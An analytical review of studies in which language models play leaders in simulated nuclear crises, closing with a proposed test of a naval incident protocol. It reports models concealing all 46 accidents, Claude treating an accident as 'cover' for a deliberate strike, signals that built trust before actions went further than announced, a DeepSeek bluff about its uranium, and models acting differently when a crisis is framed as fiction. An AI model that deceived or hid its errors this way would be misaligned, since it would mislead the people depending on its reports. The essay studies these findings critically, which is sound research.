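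The experiments are more relevant to the people on each side. A duty officer might ask a model to draft a notice that a boat is out of control, or to judge whether such a notice from the other side is true. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for testing models on nuclear policy. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still shape the assessments and options those humans receive.

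In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario.

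### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a longer and more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

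On each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and then separately chooses a public signal of what it intends and the action it actually takes. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options, which run from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side with the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game.

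A model sees its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action the signal referred to. A signal can therefore build or damage a reputation, but it cannot warn the opponent in time. Similarly, a distress message from A's boat would be too late to warn B if it arrived only after the boat had crossed the firing line.

To compare signals with actions, Payne gave each option a score that the models couldn't see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He counted an action as a match if it came within 50 points of the signal.

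| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Forecast within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Average forecasting error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |

Claude was most reliable when the stakes were low. Below 200 points on the escalation scale, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But the scale itself may account for some of the difference. If a model announced limited sanctions (20 points) and then exchanged artillery fire (60 points), its action would count as matching its signal. Higher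 up the scale, neighbouring options are as much as 150 points apart, so going one step further than announced can count as a mismatch.

The models predicted their opponents' moves fairly well on ordinary turns but badly on some decisive ones. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponent's aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose to issue a final nuclear warning, but a simulated accident turned it into all-out war.

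The clearest change from the 2024 experiments is in how models treat their opponents. Payne describes the models in Lamparth and colleagues' study as unable to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. The models in his own games kept track of reputations over many turns and described each rival in recognisably different terms. But they were no more restrained. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Payne's games also differed from the earlier ones in length and rules, so better models may not be the only reason for the change.

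### Deadlines, threats and credibility

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline before the general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median score for its most forceful action in each game was 175 points in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, which is above a threat to destroy cities. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other two models but only two of its six with a deadline.

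A model that looks restrained in unhurried tests may therefore give very different advice when time is short. But Payne's scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would mean the overthrow of their government. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story, though he thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time the better explanation.

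Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied only whether the models knew how long the game would last. In each period, two models each choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. War broke out in 65% of games when the models didn't know the number of periods, and in all 80 games when they were told there would be exactly ten. Several models reasoned that neither side would have a reason to hold back in the tenth period, so neither would hold back in the ninth, and so on back to the first. An encounter agreement that lapses on a fixed date could create the same incentive to attack, which is a reason to let it run until either side gives notice.

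Threats seldom worked in Payne's games. Models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent's next move was milder in only 77 cases (27%). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents made milder moves without being threatened. Using tactical nuclear weapons worked no better, as opponents de-escalated after only 4 of 28 uses.

Payne also concludes, mainly from the single game in which Claude played itself, that high credibility on both sides speeds up conflict. Both sides in that game earned high credibility ratings, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. But GPT-5.2's game against itself had equally high ratings and lasted all 40 turns, with neither side going beyond talk of nuclear weapons. Two games can't settle the question, but what each model credibly signalled probably mattered more than how credible it was. In open-ended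 games, GPT-5.2 reliably announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents took advantage.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also built accidents into his games, and these come closest to the case of A's runaway boat. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the simulation could replace it with an action one to three steps more forceful. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation reported the accident to the model, but the opponent saw only the more forceful action. The model could explain the accident in a later public statement, an option Payne's prompts mentioned.

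Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Some models reasoned that silence could help them. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Gemini concluded that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use that reputation to keep the territory it had gained.

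Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted a "consistent escalation bias" and did not consider that the escalation might have been unintended. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. His games can't show whether an opponent would have believed a model that admitted an accident, because no model did.

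Payne's figures allow a rough estimate of how often an opponent would have been wrong to assume that an action going further than its signal was deliberate. Actions went further than signals about 105 times in about 650 moves. Assuming every accident went further than its signal, accidents made up 44% of all such cases if the 105 includes them and 30% if they are additional to it. An opponent who assumed intent would have been right more often than wrong, but an honest admission of an accident would have been quite plausible.

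Accident and intention are easy to confuse, even with the full record. In the nineteenth turn of one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that, but Gemini had no chance to read the signal beforehand. An accident in the simulation escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war, which ended the game before GPT-5.2 could explain. Payne presents the move as a surprise that exploited GPT-5.2's reputation for bluffing, although he also reports the accident.

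Payne suggests that the models kept quiet either because ambiguity served them or because they were poor at this kind of communication. The rules of the game may also have contributed, since the models had no reward for admitting an accident, no agreed way to report one and no evidence to support a report. A and B have a better reason to be honest, since A wants its boat back and B gains nothing by sinking it. But the models kept quiet in all 46 cases, which is a good argument for having the boat report its fault automatically, as the protocol for the strait does, so that neither a model nor an officer has to decide during a crisis whether honesty is worthwhile.

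### Games in which models can send messages

In another version of Chupilkin's game, the models could write public messages, and the share of games ending in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" one period before attacking, so that neither had to fear a surprise attack, though nothing enforced this rule. Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced conflict by letting the models signal and reciprocate.

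The timing of the wars doesn't support this explanation. Of the 52 wars in games without messages, 51 began in the first period, as did 33 of the 34 in games with messages. The whole reduction of 18 wars therefore came in the first period, before any model could read a message from the other, since messages written then became visible only in the second. Perhaps the models were more patient because they knew they would be able to talk, or perhaps the mention of messages in their instructions made them think of cooperation. If patience is the explanation, a working communication line between rivals could have some value before anyone uses it. The effect also varied widely between models. Allowing messages reduced the share of games ending in war by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini but only 5 for GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet started no wars even without them.

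Ricci's game gave newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, more ways to negotiate. In 54 matches they sent 1,804 free messages but accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace offers. They had good reason to refuse a ceasefire. It stopped ordinary attacks for three turns, which gave the opponent time to finish a bomb, and it still allowed a nuclear launch at a higher cost.

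The models accepted only one peace offer in Ricci's matches. DeepSeek V4 Pro announced that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, and that its opponent, GLM 5.2, should accept a draw or face defeat. DeepSeek had only 24 units, but GLM judged the claim credible and accepted. Ricci treats this as the only successful deterrence by message in the matches. It is also an example of a false claim working when the opponent can't verify it. Ricci worked alone with a small and unbalanced set of matches, and the rules changed during the series, so his acceptance rates are only a rough guide.

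In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models send a one-sentence message and read their opponent's before each move. The models changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Most of the reduction came from two models that had been switching almost every round. Steadier behaviour is easier for an opponent to predict, but the experiment measured persistence, not honesty, so a model that announced peace and attacked every round would count as steady.

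None of these games included a hotline with fixed formats, or any way to check a message against something the other side could observe.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, wanted to know whether a model's choices are stable enough to describe. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, contains 151 scenarios by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and acquiring nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

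In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Two Chinese models marked the extremes: ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear option in 8% of its answers and GLM-4.7 in 23%. Across all models, nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

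This result looks far milder than Payne's finding that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, partly because the benchmark counts single answers and Payne counts whole games. His games averaged 16 turns, or about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it, so the number of decisions could explain about half of his figure. His rules, which give territory to the more forceful side, and the growing tension within each game probably explain much of the rest.

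The models often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model twice whether to trust a message from A's boat might get a different answer the second time. But consistency doesn't make advice safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

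The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the sentences that added pressure raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points for any model. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the difference between countries may be strategically reasonable, since real nuclear doctrines differ.

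The benchmark gives models no way to signal privately, ask for more information or attach conditions to an answer. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 of those answers proposed conditional cooperation. This suggests that forced choices hide some of the bargaining that matters most between rivals.

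### How much the simulations can show

Three of the four studies that pitted models against each other rewarded getting the better of the opponent. Payne's gave territory to the more forceful side, Ricci's gave three points for a win and one for a draw, and models in Chupilkin's were told that the best outcome was to attack an opponent that did nothing. The models' escalation is therefore not surprising. But the rewards don't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in open-ended games even when it was losing. Payne suspects that it learned to avoid escalation in training, but admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The larger problem for the strait is that none of these three studies included a case where both sides lose if one fires.

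Payne says his 21 games are enough to identify major patterns, but not enough for statistical confidence in every finding. The benchmark is a reason for more caution, because if a model often changes its answer to an identical prompt, a single game could easily have ended differently. Having 329 turns doesn't remove this problem, since each turn depends on the ones before it. The models' silence about accidents is better supported, because it held for all three models in 18 games.

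The prompts may also have shaped what the models did. Payne told the model playing one state that its leader was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini then wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Payne defends these descriptions by saying that models need a recognisable setting to reason about, that each model played both sides, and that different models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. Those differences show that the choice of model matters, but they don't rule out an effect from the prompt.

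A model that recognises a crisis as fiction may also act differently than it would in a real one. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but that all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Framing therefore affects how models respond, but this doesn't show how a model would act in a real crisis, where it might be more cautious or refuse to help. None of these studies appears to have measured whether a model believed its crisis was real.

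There is still little evidence comparing the models with people. Payne likens his models' behaviour to that of Cold War leaders, but no people played his games. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers either. They explain that experts disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need answers from a wide range of them, which they recommend collecting. Without human data, we don't know whether human players would have admitted more of the 46 accidents.

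The models' written reasons are uncertain evidence of how they decide. Payne argues that they probably reflect the decision process, because each model writes its assessment before it chooses and the two usually agree. But in open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. No model disclosed an accident, and that behavior is better evidence than any model's explanation for not doing so.

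### A test of the patrol-boat protocol

A direct test would recreate the encounter in the strait. B's boats guard an anchored ship, so they can't move away. They will fire when a boat from A reaches the half-mile line unless an officer advised by a language model vetoes the shot. On A's side, another model is told either that the boat has lost its navigation or that A's commanders have ordered an attack, and it decides what to tell B. Each message arrives before B has to decide, which Payne's rules did not allow.

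The test should measure separately whether A's model discloses faults and whether B's model believes the reports. In half of the encounters, A's model would choose whether to report a fault, and whether to fake one during an attack. In the other half, the researchers would send the reports themselves, some true and some false, so that they could measure whether B believes an admission even if no model ever volunteers one.

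| What B receives | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often B's adviser recommends firing on a broken boat |
| An explanation in free text | Whether words alone make a difference |
| A signed report in the agreed format | Whether a fixed format adds anything |
| The same report from a boat that also slows to 5 knots | Whether behaviour that B can see adds more than the message |

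The results should count both the broken boats that B fires on and the attacks it fails to stop. Suppose that 80 of 100 encounters are faults and 20 are attacks, and that reports reduce the share of broken boats that B fires on from 30% to 15%. Under the losses used earlier for surprise attacks, B loses 2 for each broken boat it fires on and an extra 5 for each attack it fails to stop. Firing on 12 fewer broken boats reduces B's losses by 24, so the reports help B only if they lead it to hold fire in fewer than five additional attacks.

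The researchers would need about 120 separate encounters with broken boats in each of the four conditions, and a similar number of attacks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%. They should repeat each encounter several times, as Jensen and colleagues did, to measure how often the advice changes by chance. They could also label some encounters as exercises and others as live operations. If the label changed the advice, results from exercises would be a poor guide to real use. Identical advice, however, wouldn't prove that the models had treated either label as true.

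Naval officers should judge the same encounters without a model's help, with the same three minutes for each. A simple program that follows the protocol without a language model should also judge them. If that program makes as few mistakes as the best language model, neither navy has much reason to put a language model between the message and the officer.
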